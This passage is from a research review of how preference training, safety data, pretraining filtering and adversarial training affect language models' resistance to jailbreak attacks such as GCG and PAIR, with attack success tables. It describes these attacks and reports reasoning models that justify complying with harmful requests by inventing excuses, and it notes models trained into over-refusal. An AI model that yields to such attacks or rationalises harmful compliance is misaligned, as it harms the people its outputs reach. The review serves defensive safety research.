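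Meta's preference-training rounds involved much imitation. In the earlier rounds, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt, used the reward model to choose the best, and fine-tuned on that answer. Later, it added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses the reward to adjust the model directly. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for the selection step, and Meta trained the smaller models on the selected answers.

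Llama-2-7B-Chat was therefore partly a copy of a larger model, so it is harder to attribute the weakness of Meade and colleagues' copy to imitation alone. The important differences could be the number of harmful requests the examples covered, the repeated selection of better answers, or the final PPO stage.

Meta can't have designed Llama 2's RLHF procedure around GCG, because it published the Llama 2 paper in July 2023, the same month that Zou and colleagues published the attack. If RLHF made the model robust, it did so as a side effect of training for ordinary safety. It is unclear how much each round of RLHF contributed, because Meta released only the final chat models and outsiders can't run GCG on all five versions to see when the resistance appeared.

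### Experiments that start from the same model

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared training methods more directly. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct light supervised training, then trained four versions of it on the same 2,000 prompts with matched compute. The first was trained to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The second used a form of DPO with an added imitation term. The other two used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, with rewards for safe replies to harmful prompts and useful replies to harmless ones. Only one of these two wrote out its reasoning before answering.

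The researchers then ran four attacks on HarmBench requests, including GCG and PAIR. Reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. On average, reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than imitation with reasoning. Increasing the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% made models trained by reinforcement learning safer but had little effect on those trained by imitation or DPO. Kim and colleagues tried other settings for these two methods, but this did not solve the problem.

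In this experiment, DPO behaved more like imitation than like reinforcement learning. DPO and imitation both learned from a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning used new answers that the model produced during training. This suggests that learning from comparisons may matter less than correcting the model's own mistakes as it trains.

The results for GCG alone are less favorable to reinforcement learning. Imitation with reasoning resisted GCG better than reinforcement learning without reasoning, but the reverse was true for PAIR. Reasoning probably helped because GCG sometimes made the model write a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, and the model then gave a safe final answer.

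Comparing the two methods is fairer when both use reasoning. For models trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, Kim and colleagues' figures imply an ASR under GCG of about 10% with reinforcement learning and 18% with imitation. Under PAIR, among replies with properly formatted reasoning, the rates were about 6% and 27%. Reinforcement learning did better under both attacks, but by much less under GCG. These results come from one small model, so larger models may behave differently.

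*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) compares three methods that use a model's current answers. In each case, the model trained alongside a second model that wrote adversarial prompts. Two of the methods, variants of DPO and the related IPO, used preference pairs. The third was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench requests.

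| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, GCG | Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR | Llama-3.1-8B, GCG | Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.6% | 45.0% | 42.8% | 42.5% |
| DPO variant | 25.3% | 7.2% | 24.4% | 9.1% |
| IPO variant | 30.0% | 8.4% | 35.3% | 10.3% |
| GRPO | 32.9% | 15.0% | 9.4% | 7.6% |

All three methods made both models more robust, but none was consistently best. GRPO gave the weakest protection against GCG on Qwen and by far the strongest on Llama. Its rewards fluctuated a lot during training on Qwen, which may partly explain the weak result there. Because the two models differed so much, results from one model are a poor basis for ranking the methods in general.

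### More training, and what comes after it

The evidence on how the amount of preference training affects resistance is better for fixed jailbreaks than for GCG. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, applied DPO to two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using pairs of safer and less safe answers. The average ASR fell from 41.1% to 2.7% for one ready-made jailbreak template and from 28.8% to 1.7% for a second. In a separate test on the smallest model, the ASR for the second template fell further as the number of pairs grew. Pairs filtered for a clear contrast worked better than the original data.

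Later training could undo much of this protection. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the DPO models on ordinary harmless instructions, the two rates rose to 43.6% and 14.9%. The same fine-tuning raised the original models' rates to 73.5% and 39.4%, so DPO still provided some protection. But on the first template, the DPO models ended up slightly more vulnerable than the original models had been before any of this training. Two models with identical preference training could therefore differ greatly in robustness because of their later training.

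More intense training can also cause problems. *QA-LIGN* (2025) reports that DPO with smaller batches may make a model safer but less helpful on harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues found that heavier imitation training before reinforcement learning led to a worse final balance, apparently because the model produced less varied answers for the later training to select from.

Imitation can work well against attacks that appear in the training examples. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a form of supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer a jailbreak prompt as it would answer the plain request. This training cut the ASR for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on one set of harmful requests from 67.8% to 2.9%. Across the models tested, DPO often reduced the ASR by as much or more, but it also reduced helpfulness more.

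In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on examples of several jailbreaks reduced the average harmfulness score for GCG prompts from 0.308 to 0.038 and then to zero as the number of examples increased. The paper attributes this drop to the simple patterns in those prompts. The finding doesn't contradict Meade and colleagues' results, because a model that has learned to recognize existing suffixes may still be vulnerable to suffixes found by a new search.

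The model used to produce the examples matters too. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that a safety dataset made with DeepSeek-R1 worked well on models derived from R1 but less reliably on a model from another family. A mismatch like this could weaken some imitation models, but probably not the copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had the same pretraining as its teacher.

### Why penalizing bad answers might teach more

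Once a model rarely gives harmful answers, making them extremely unlikely barely lowers its imitation loss. Suppose a teacher model begins its reply to a harmful request by agreeing once in a million times, and the student model does so once in a hundred. If every training example shows a refusal, the student's loss on beginning with a refusal is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. Matching the teacher exactly would lower the loss by no more than that.

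In ordinary use, the teacher and the student trained to imitate it both seem to refuse almost every harmful request. But GCG has to make the teacher 10,000 times as likely to begin by agreeing just to match the student's starting probability. An imitation model could therefore look almost as safe as its teacher and still be much easier to attack. Meade and colleagues did not measure these probabilities, so this is only a possible explanation for why their copy of Llama 2 was easier to attack.

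Such reductions still lower the DPO loss because it depends on the logarithm of the worse answer's probability. With β = 0.1, lowering that probability from 0.01 to 0.000001 adds 0.1 × ln 10,000, or 0.92, to the quantity inside σ. If that quantity starts at zero, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34, even if the better answer's probability stays the same. The gradient of the loss shrinks as the quantity grows, but in this example it is still more than half its initial size.

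DPO also trains the model on the worse answer in each pair, which contains text that a refusal never does. If that answer agrees to the request and then gives instructions, DPO can lower the probability of each later step given the harmful text before it. Imitation and RLHF rarely train a model on such text.

These arguments fit DPO better than the training of Llama-2-Chat, for which Meta selected good answers and then used PPO. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training mostly affected the first few tokens, so the model probably doesn't resist GCG mainly by suppressing harmful text later in a response.

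DPO can also fail to produce refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use it on a small Brazilian Portuguese model that complied with harmful requests, none of which changed this behavior. DPO can still score well on its own training measures in such cases, because they compare the probabilities of two given answers and don't test which tokens the model picks when it generates its own.

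Suppose training raises a refusal's probability from 0.000001 to 0.0001 and lowers a harmful answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.1. The ratio between them has improved 500-fold, and the training software would count the pair as correctly ranked, but the harmful answer is still 1,000 times as likely as the refusal.

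## What the safety training data contain

Two models given the same kind of training can refuse differently because they learned from different examples. Safety datasets vary in at least four ways that could affect robustness: how many harmful requests they contain, how many kinds of harm those requests cover, whether any of the requests are disguised, and whether the example answers explain the refusal. Developers usually change several of these at once, so few experiments isolate the effect of one. Most of the experiments also use ready-made jailbreaks instead of an optimization attack like GCG.

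### How many harmful requests

A model trained on few refusals may learn to refuse only requests that closely resemble the examples. Disguising a request or adding an adversarial suffix could then make it different enough from those examples that the model answers. With more examples, fewer requests should get through this way.

While developing Llama 2, Meta tested how the amount of safety data affected the model. The company trained six versions on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples (*Llama 2*, 2023). With more safety data, the average score from Meta's safety reward model rose, and the worst-scoring answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score hardly changed.

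The disappearance of the worst answers is the more relevant result, because an attacker needs only one bad answer. But people wrote the prompts, and the company's own reward model scored the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra data made the model harder to break with an automated search.

Guan and colleagues measured how the amount of training data affects a jailbreak's success. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B using DPO on different numbers of answer pairs, drawn either from a full dataset or from a filtered subset in which every pair had one safe and one unsafe answer. They then tested each version with the same ready-made jailbreak template.

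| Answer pairs | ASR, full dataset | ASR, filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (full) or 5,406 (filtered) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | none available |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | none available |

The model's attack success rate was 34.9% before DPO, and training on 100 pairs barely changed it. Two thousand filtered pairs worked about as well as 40,000 from the full dataset. Guan and colleagues point out that larger sets also meant more training steps, so some of the improvement may come from longer training rather than the additional requests.

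Some of the improvement may also come from the model refusing more requests in general. The version trained on all 5,406 filtered pairs refused 69.2% of a set of harmless requests, up from 47.6% before training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same pairs reduced the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B from 29.7% to zero while its over-refusal rate fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%. The full dataset, with more than ten times as many pairs, reduced Llama's ASR only to 12.5%.

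Other work also suggests that the quality of safety examples can matter more than their number. *MART* (2023) varied how strictly it selected safety examples, with stricter thresholds leaving fewer of them. Safety stayed fairly stable over the whole range and did not rise steadily with the number of examples. Adding examples can also make a model overcautious. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), a model trained on 2,000 safety examples was overcautious on more than half of a set of test questions. GCG broke Saferpaca, which had the same number of safety examples, within a few steps. Apparently, a dataset can be large enough to make a model overcautious without making it robust.

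### How many kinds of harm

If a model learns to refuse requests about weapons, fraud and harassment separately, it would not learn to refuse requests about any of these subjects missing from the dataset. If it learns something more general, training on a few subjects might be enough. Yeo and colleagues found features in Gemma and Llama that suggest a mixture of the two, since some were common to all seven categories of harm and others were specific to some of them.

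Guan and colleagues tested this by training separate copies of a model on answer pairs about different kinds of harm. They used 1,500 pairs each for physical harm, toxicity and a general mixture, and 787 for cybercrime because fewer were available. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3.1-8B under a fixed jailbreak template, averaged over three training runs.

| Requests tested | Before DPO | Trained on general mixture | Trained on cybercrime | Trained on physical harm | Trained on toxicity |
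|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 37.3% | 7.1% | 17.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Cybercrime | 61.2% | 24.9% | 42.3% | 24.9% | 35.8% |
| Physical harm | 40.0% | 14.7% | 21.8% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| Toxicity | 13.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.1% |

Refusals carried over surprisingly well to kinds of requests that were not in the training data. A model trained only on physical harm did about as well on every kind of request as one trained on the mixture. It also did much better on cybercrime requests than the model trained on cybercrime, though this may be because there were fewer cybercrime pairs.

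The pattern was weaker on Qwen2.5-14B. Training on cybercrime barely changed its ASR on cybercrime requests (37.3% before, 38.3% after), while training on physical harm reduced it to 28.4%. Each test had only about 70 requests, so small differences mean little. Still, neither model's results give much reason to think that a dataset has to include every kind of harm.

Cybercrime requests remained the hardest for Llama to refuse, regardless of which subjects its safety training covered. Gaps in the safety data may therefore not fully explain why a model is weak on some subjects, such as those Mazeika and colleagues found in HarmBench. Some requests could be harder to recognize as harmful, or the model might have learned more about the subject and so have more information to reveal.

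### Whether the requests are disguised

A dataset of plainly worded harmful requests may teach a model to react to the wording. Adding disguised versions of the same requests should encourage it to respond to what the user is asking for. But the model may instead learn to recognize those disguises, and then a new disguise would still work.

Meta's safety data included many disguised requests. Meta asked annotators to combine a harmful subject with a style of attack, such as a false premise, a metaphor, role play, deliberate misspelling or a language other than English. *Llama 2* compares two intermediate versions of the chat model, one with adversarial prompts in its RLHF stage and one without. The version with adversarial prompts got higher safety scores, with fewer answers scoring near zero, and about the same helpfulness scores.

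This comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of adversarial prompts, but like the experiment on quantity, it is weakened by its reliance on Meta's reward model for safety scores and on test prompts written by people. The paper suggests that RLHF may make a model more robust to jailbreaks, but does not test this with an optimization attack. Some developers go further and generate attacks against the model while they train it.

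### Training on a benchmark's own requests

Developers may also train models on the same requests that researchers later use to test them. A model could then do well on the test by memorizing those requests. Xu and colleagues examined whether memorization could explain the low attack success rates of some newer models on HarmBench.

The researchers repeated their tests on new requests unlike those in HarmBench. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on HarmBench to see how much direct exposure would help. Each row of the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over 13 attacks and two models.

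| Models | HarmBench requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same two, fine-tuned on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 22.8% |

Xu and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced the ASR by 27.9% on HarmBench and 26.1% on the new requests. Their averages show that these are percentage points and that the ASR fell by almost half in both cases. The newer models' ASR was 40.2 points lower than that of the older models before fine-tuning on HarmBench, and 36.0 points lower on the new requests, but this comparison counts only o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as newer models. DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, which are also newer, had no such advantage.

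Xu and colleagues conclude that benchmark leakage is not the main reason for the newer models' robustness. Results on new requests support this, because the models' advantage shrank by only about four points, whereas an advantage that came from memorizing HarmBench should have largely disappeared.

They also attribute most of the improvement to better data selection, several stages of safety training and more testing by people who try to break the models. The experiment gives less support to that claim. Fine-tuning on a single benchmark closed about 70% of the gap between the older and newer models on both sets of requests. Training on many requests similar to HarmBench's could therefore explain most of the newer models' lead, even if their developers never used the benchmark. The fine-tuned models were still 10 to 12 points worse, but filters around o1-mini and Claude, which are closed models,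 could account for some of that difference.

The published results for the fine-tuned Qwen model on the new requests are identical, for all 13 attacks, to those for the fine-tuned Mistral model on HarmBench, which looks like a copying error. The paper's two tables also imply different averages, 52% and 62%, for the original Qwen model on the new requests. Qwen2.5-7B is a doubtful choice for a model that predates HarmBench, since Alibaba released it several months after the benchmark.

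Mistral's results alone are less favorable. Fine-tuning reduced its average ASR by 35 points on HarmBench (from 63.6% to 28.2%) but by only 18 points, about half as much, on the new requests (from 55.2% to 37.1%).

The benefit of the extra safety data also depended on the attack, at least for Mistral. Against the attack that varies ready-made templates, a familiar kind of disguise, the model's ASR fell from 74.5% to zero on HarmBench and from 62% to 10% on the new requests. Against the search most similar to GCG, it fell from 91% to 64% on HarmBench but only from 94% to 92% on the new requests.

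### Whether the answers explain the refusal

A model trained on thousands of nearly identical refusals mostly learns how to begin its reply. Answers that explain what is harmful about a request could also strengthen the connection between the request's content and the decision to refuse. These explanations also differ from one request to the next, so the model has more to learn beyond the first few tokens.

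The Llama 2 annotators wrote answers of this kind. Meta's guidelines told them to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks and, where possible, add useful information. Yet Qi and colleagues found that the safety tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat mainly affected the first few tokens of its responses. An explanation that comes after the refusal may have limited effect, because the opening tokens have already determined whether the model refuses.

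In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the training examples put the explanation before the answer. To create them, developers give a model a request and written safety rules, and the model writes reasoning that applies the rules, followed by an answer. A second model, which also has the rules, filters out poor examples. The developers then fine-tune on the remaining examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the trained model has to recall them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that comply with the rules.

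Xu and colleagues list deliberative alignment among the methods OpenAI used for o1-mini, which had the lowest average attack success rate of their ten models. The search most similar to GCG never succeeded against o1-mini, but it also never succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for which they do not list deliberative alignment. They list separate guardrails for both models, so the training may not fully explain these results.

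Open models provide a cleaner test, and they show that reasoning alone does not make a model safer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models whose reasoning training covered mathematics, science or code and included no safety examples. Compliance with plainly worded harmful requests rose from under 5% before this training to between 60% and 95% after it.

The models could still recognize harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to label the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models correctly labeled 95% to 99% as unsafe. But in many cases, a model first wrote in its reasoning that the request was harmful and then added an excuse, such as that the user might be a researcher or a novelist.

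Yong and Bach studied how these excuses affected one model's activations in 102 examples they had checked by hand. A sentence containing an excuse weakened the model's internal signal of harm and strengthened its tendency to comply. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, the new sentence had little effect on either. Artificially strengthening the harm signal after an excuse made the model refuse more often. The excuses therefore seem to help cause compliance, not just describe a decision the model had already made.

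To prevent this, Yong and Bach retrained one Qwen and one Llama model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning problems mixed with 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 requests with answers that reason from AI companies' usage policies. The table shows the share of requests whose final answer contained at least some harmful detail.

| Test | Qwen, no safety examples | Llama, no safety examples | Qwen, 50 examples | Llama, 50 examples |
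|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 80.2% | 81.7% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Adaptive attack | 85.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Reworded requests | 88.6% | 89.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Agreeing opening supplied | 92.1% | 93.8% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| Varied disguises (WildJailbreak) | 90.7% | 94.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |

Training on fifty examples restored most of the resistance, and the Qwen model did as well as before on science and mathematics tests. The training made the model more likely to refuse in spite of the excuses, which still appeared in about 37% of its safe responses.

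Disguised requests still succeeded two to four times as often as plain ones. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples only lowered Llama's ASR on WildJailbreak from 24.6% to 21.4%. Yong and Bach conclude that the training data need adversarial requests as well as plain ones. RECAP, which trains a model to recover from flawed reasoning, was the best of the other methods they compared on Llama, with an ASR of 0.3% on plain requests and 11.3% on WildJailbreak. With SafeChain, another set of safety examples with written reasoning, the two rates were 22.3% and 47.0%, so including reasoning in the answers doesn't guarantee a low ASR.

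The experiment does not show how much the reasoning in the 50 answers contributed, because Yong and Bach did not report a comparison with refusals without reasoning for the same requests. The original Qwen model already refused nearly all plain requests, so the examples may have preserved refusals that the other training would have weakened. Teaching a model to refuse in the first place could take far more data.

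It is also unclear how well the models would resist a thorough search. The adaptive attack in the table succeeded only 14.3% and 16.7% of the time, whereas the same method succeeded against Llama-3-8B 97% of the time in Xu and colleagues' tests. Yong and Bach group it with simple attacks, so they may have used a less extensive version. The best evidence on GCG is still the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which models that reasoned before answering resisted it better than those that didn't.

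### Filtering the pretraining data

Safety tuning trains a model to withhold dangerous information it has learned. Developers can also try to keep such information out of the model by removing text from its pretraining data. If this works, an attack that gets past the model's refusal should extract little dangerous information.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering the data. They wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, and they measured this knowledge with questions about related but less dangerous biology. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main pretraining data. In the milder version, a classifier also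 checked the flagged documents for the last phase of pretraining and let some of them back in.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the biology questions and about as well on general knowledge. The main test was whether further training could restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts the activations harmful text produces.

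O'Brien and colleagues also tested two prompt attacks. One placed 16 example questions and answers before each question, and the other, a version of GCG, searched for a single string to use with every question. Both attacks succeeded less often against the filtered models than against the unfiltered one. On average, filtering worked better than circuit breaking against GCG but worse against the example questions. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models more resistant to the example questions than filtering alone did.

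These GCG results are not comparable with the attack success rates of chat models. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to hold conversations, and they counted correct answers to biology questions, not harmful replies to requests that a model would normally refuse. An attack could overcome a filtered model's refusals just as easily, but the model would have less information to give. A filtered model could also use dangerous information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the questions again. Filtering would probably do little to prevent scam emails or harassment, which require no special knowledge.

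Removing offensive text from pretraining data may make safety tuning harder. *Llama 2* reports that models pretrained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer tuning examples to become reasonably safe, and gives this as one reason Meta did not filter more aggressively. A model that has seen offensive text may have a clearer internal representation of it, which later training can connect to a refusal.

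*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested a similar idea by using GCG to attack models whose pretraining data contained either no toxic text or 10% toxic text. On 200 AdvBench requests, GCG succeeded 80% of the time against the first model and 82% against the second. Steering the models' activations away from toxic output had a much larger effect than the choice of pretraining data, lowering the rates to 46% and 38.5%. With steering, the model trained on toxic data did better by 7.5 points, but the margin of error is nearly 10 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

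Filtering could still contribute to the differences between existing open models, but outsiders have no good way to check. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers say they filter harmful text from their pretraining data, but that none has published precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked.

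## Training a model against the attack itself

Safety examples usually stay the same throughout training, whereas an optimization attack adapts to the finished model. In adversarial training, developers run the attack while the model is still learning and teach the model to refuse the prompts the attack finds. This is slow with GCG, which takes about 20 minutes to attack one request on a seven-billion-parameter model. In an earlier experiment, researchers prepared all the attacked prompts in advance to save time, but the results were poor. Mazeika and colleagues found a faster way to keep the attack up to date with the model, which they published with HarmBench as Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2).

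### How R2D2 works

R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts, each paired with the agreeing opening that GCG tries to produce. Every training step has four parts:

1. The program draws eight prompts from the pool.
2. It runs GCG on them briefly, against the model as it currently stands, and keeps the changed prompts in the pool.
3. It computes one loss that pushes the model away from the agreeing opening and another that pushes it toward a fixed refusal.
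4. It adds the loss from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on chat data, which helps keep the model useful, and adjusts the parameters to lower the total.

Every 50 steps, the program also resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

The pool saves computation because each search continues from where it last stopped. Over 500 training steps, the program updates 4,000 prompts. Running GCG from scratch each time would take more than 1,300 hours on a single processor. The whole R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours.

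The two losses on attacked prompts are:

L_away = −log(1 − p_harm)

L_toward = −log p_refusal

Here p_harm is the probability of the agreeing opening and p_refusal is the probability of the refusal. Suppose GCG has found a suffix that gives a p_harm of 0.5 and a p_refusal of 0.2. The losses are then 0.69 and 1.61, for a total of 2.30. If training lowers p_harm to 0.05 and raises p_refusal to 0.9, the losses fall to 0.05 and 0.11, for a total of 0.16.

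Like the imitation loss, L_away does little to lower the probability of an opening that is already unlikely. But R2D2 computes the loss after GCG has optimized a suffix to raise p_harm again, so an opening that is unlikely on the plain request still produces a large loss if a suffix can easily bring it back.

### What R2D2 stopped

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral-7B. Across all types of text request in HarmBench, GCG had an ASR of 5.9% against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat and 30.2% against Llama-2-13B-Chat. In a more detailed breakdown, where the overall rate for R2D2 is 5.5%, GCG succeeded on none of the self-contained requests, 21% of those with a supporting document and 1% of the copyright requests.

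Zephyr-7B is the most natural comparison because it starts from the same base model and uses much of the same chat data and code. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on self-contained requests.

| Attack | Zephyr-7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| Search that evolves handwritten jailbreaks | 97.5% | 10.5% |
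| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP, a search similar to PAIR | 83.0% | 76.5% |

R2D2 lowered the ASR for every attack, including some it had not trained on. But the improvement was small for PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the whole request in plain language. PAIR succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat only 7.5% of the time, even though that model was much easier to break with GCG than R2D2 was. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may have to include several kinds of attack to produce general resistance.

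### What the comparison shows about cause

R2D2 and Zephyr share a base model, so the drop in GCG's success rate from 90.5% on Zephyr to zero on R2D2 must come from their later training. R2D2 is therefore some of the clearest evidence that training can produce resistance to GCG.

It is less clear which part of the training was responsible. R2D2 added training on harmful requests and refusals, and it left out Zephyr's DPO for helpfulness. The large difference on plain requests shows that R2D2 learned to refuse plain prompts as well as attacked ones. To isolate the effect of the attacks, researchers would need a third model trained with the same losses and harmful requests but no suffixes.

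GCG also failed to reach a low loss on the R2D2 model, which fits Beyer and colleagues' suggestion that the model may have learned mainly to avoid the usual openings. Even if training against the attack was essential to R2D2's resistance, it can't explain why Llama-2-Chat resists GCG, since Meta trained Llama-2-Chat before GCG was published.

### Attacking activations instead of text

GCG is slow because it has to choose among whole tokens. Activations can change by any amount, so gradients lead quickly to a harmful change. Latent adversarial training uses this shortcut. At each step, the program first finds a change to the model's activations that makes a harmful answer likely, then trains the model to refuse despite the change:

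δ* = the change δ, with |δ| ≤ ε, that makes the harmful answer most likely

training loss = −log p(refusal | activations + δ*) + a penalty on the harmful answer

The limit ε keeps the change small enough that the model could still answer sensibly. Without it, the program could overwrite everything the model had computed about the request.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, changed activations at four layers and the numerical representations of the input tokens. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

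The experiment on Llama-3-8B also includes the control that R2D2 lacks, a version trained without attacks. This version learned from pairs of harmful and harmless answers, with losses that pushed it toward refusal and away from the harmful answer. Another version had the same kind of training with the internal attacks added. The table shows each version's average ASR over three training runs.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
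|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Start of harmful answer supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

Refusal training without attacks accounts for most of the improvement under GCG. This training combined imitation with a penalty for harmful answers, so the result fits the idea that learning what to avoid makes refusals more robust. Adding the attacks to training removed most of GCG's remaining successes. Including the attacks mattered more for PAIR, where refusal training alone seems to have made the model slightly more vulnerable.

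The version with internal attacks used nine times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of those attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues also estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks their judge counted as successful had failed. Very low rates are therefore hard to compare, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain the drop from 19.7% to 3.9%.

Researchers can also choose how to change activations without running a search. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that GCG, PAIR and two other kinds of attack all shifted activations away from the refusal direction in three models. When the researchers restored the projection on that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks almost entirely stopped working.

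Yu and colleagues then trained models to refuse harmful requests even when this signal was suppressed. During training, they replaced a harmful request's projection on the refusal direction with the average for harmless requests. If a harmful request had a projection of 8 and harmless ones averaged 1, they would set the projection to 1 and leave the other parts of the activations unchanged. The model would then have to rely on other signs that the request was harmful. They report that this made all three models considerably more robust, with much less computing than earlier adversarial training. Attacks that suppress several signals at once might still work, since Wollschläger and colleagues found more than one direction that controls refusal.

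### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations a model needs to produce a harmful answer. The model then cannot continue properly even after it has begun to comply, whereas the training methods described so far teach it to refuse.

The method needs two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and other text on which the model should behave as before. Training compares the activations of the model being changed, h_new, with those of a fixed copy of the original, h_old:

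L_break = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) on harmful text

L_keep = |h_old − h_new| on other text

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude. If the original activations on a harmful answer are (3, 4), the cosine is 1 when the new ones are also (3, 4), 0.8 when they are (0, 5), and 0 when they are (4, −3). At 0, L_break stops changing the activations. Training starts with all the weight on L_break and gradually shifts weight to the other loss until the two count equally.

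When a model already refused harmful requests, Zou, Phan and colleagues often removed the request from the training text and kept only the answer. Leaving the request in might trigger the model's refusal mechanism and prevent the activations that the training is meant to disrupt.

They reported the following ASRs on HarmBench requests. The last row averages the plain requests and nine attacks.

| Test | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
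|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Start of harmful answer supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

R2D2 resisted GCG slightly better than Mistral with circuit breakers, but it did much worse against most of the attacks it had not trained on. It did 42 points worse when the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer. R2D2's training losses concern the opening of a reply, so they help less once the opening has been written. Circuit breakers act on the activations throughout a harmful answer.

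The protection from circuit breakers still depended on the training data. Zou, Phan and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm. Each model resisted attacks in its own category well, but training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less to other categories than training on a broad one. Guan and colleagues later found a similar weakness when training with DPO on cybercrime data. Developers who use circuit breakers therefore still have to anticipate the kinds of answers they want to prevent, even though they don't have to anticipate every attack.

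### What stronger tests found

These early results suggested that changing a model's internal representations might protect it against attacks in general. Later tests used a wider range of attacks, and their results were much less favorable.

*MixAT* (2025) compared several defenses on 40 HarmBench requests. GCG never succeeded against R2D2, but paraphrasing the requests worked 65% of the time. A version of Zephyr-7B trained only on paraphrases had the opposite weakness, with paraphrases succeeding 2.5% of the time and GCG 55%. For each of these two models, 77.5% of the requests succeeded under at least one attack. This is good evidence that adversarial training can protect a model against the type of attack used in training while giving it almost no protection against another.

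The method in *MixAT* combines the two by paraphrasing requests and then changing the model's internal representations of them. After this training, at least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests to Llama-3-8B. Including some GCG suffixes in the training lowered this to 15%. The 25% figure rose to 52.5% when training used attacks prepared in advance on the original model, rather than attacks updated as the model changed.

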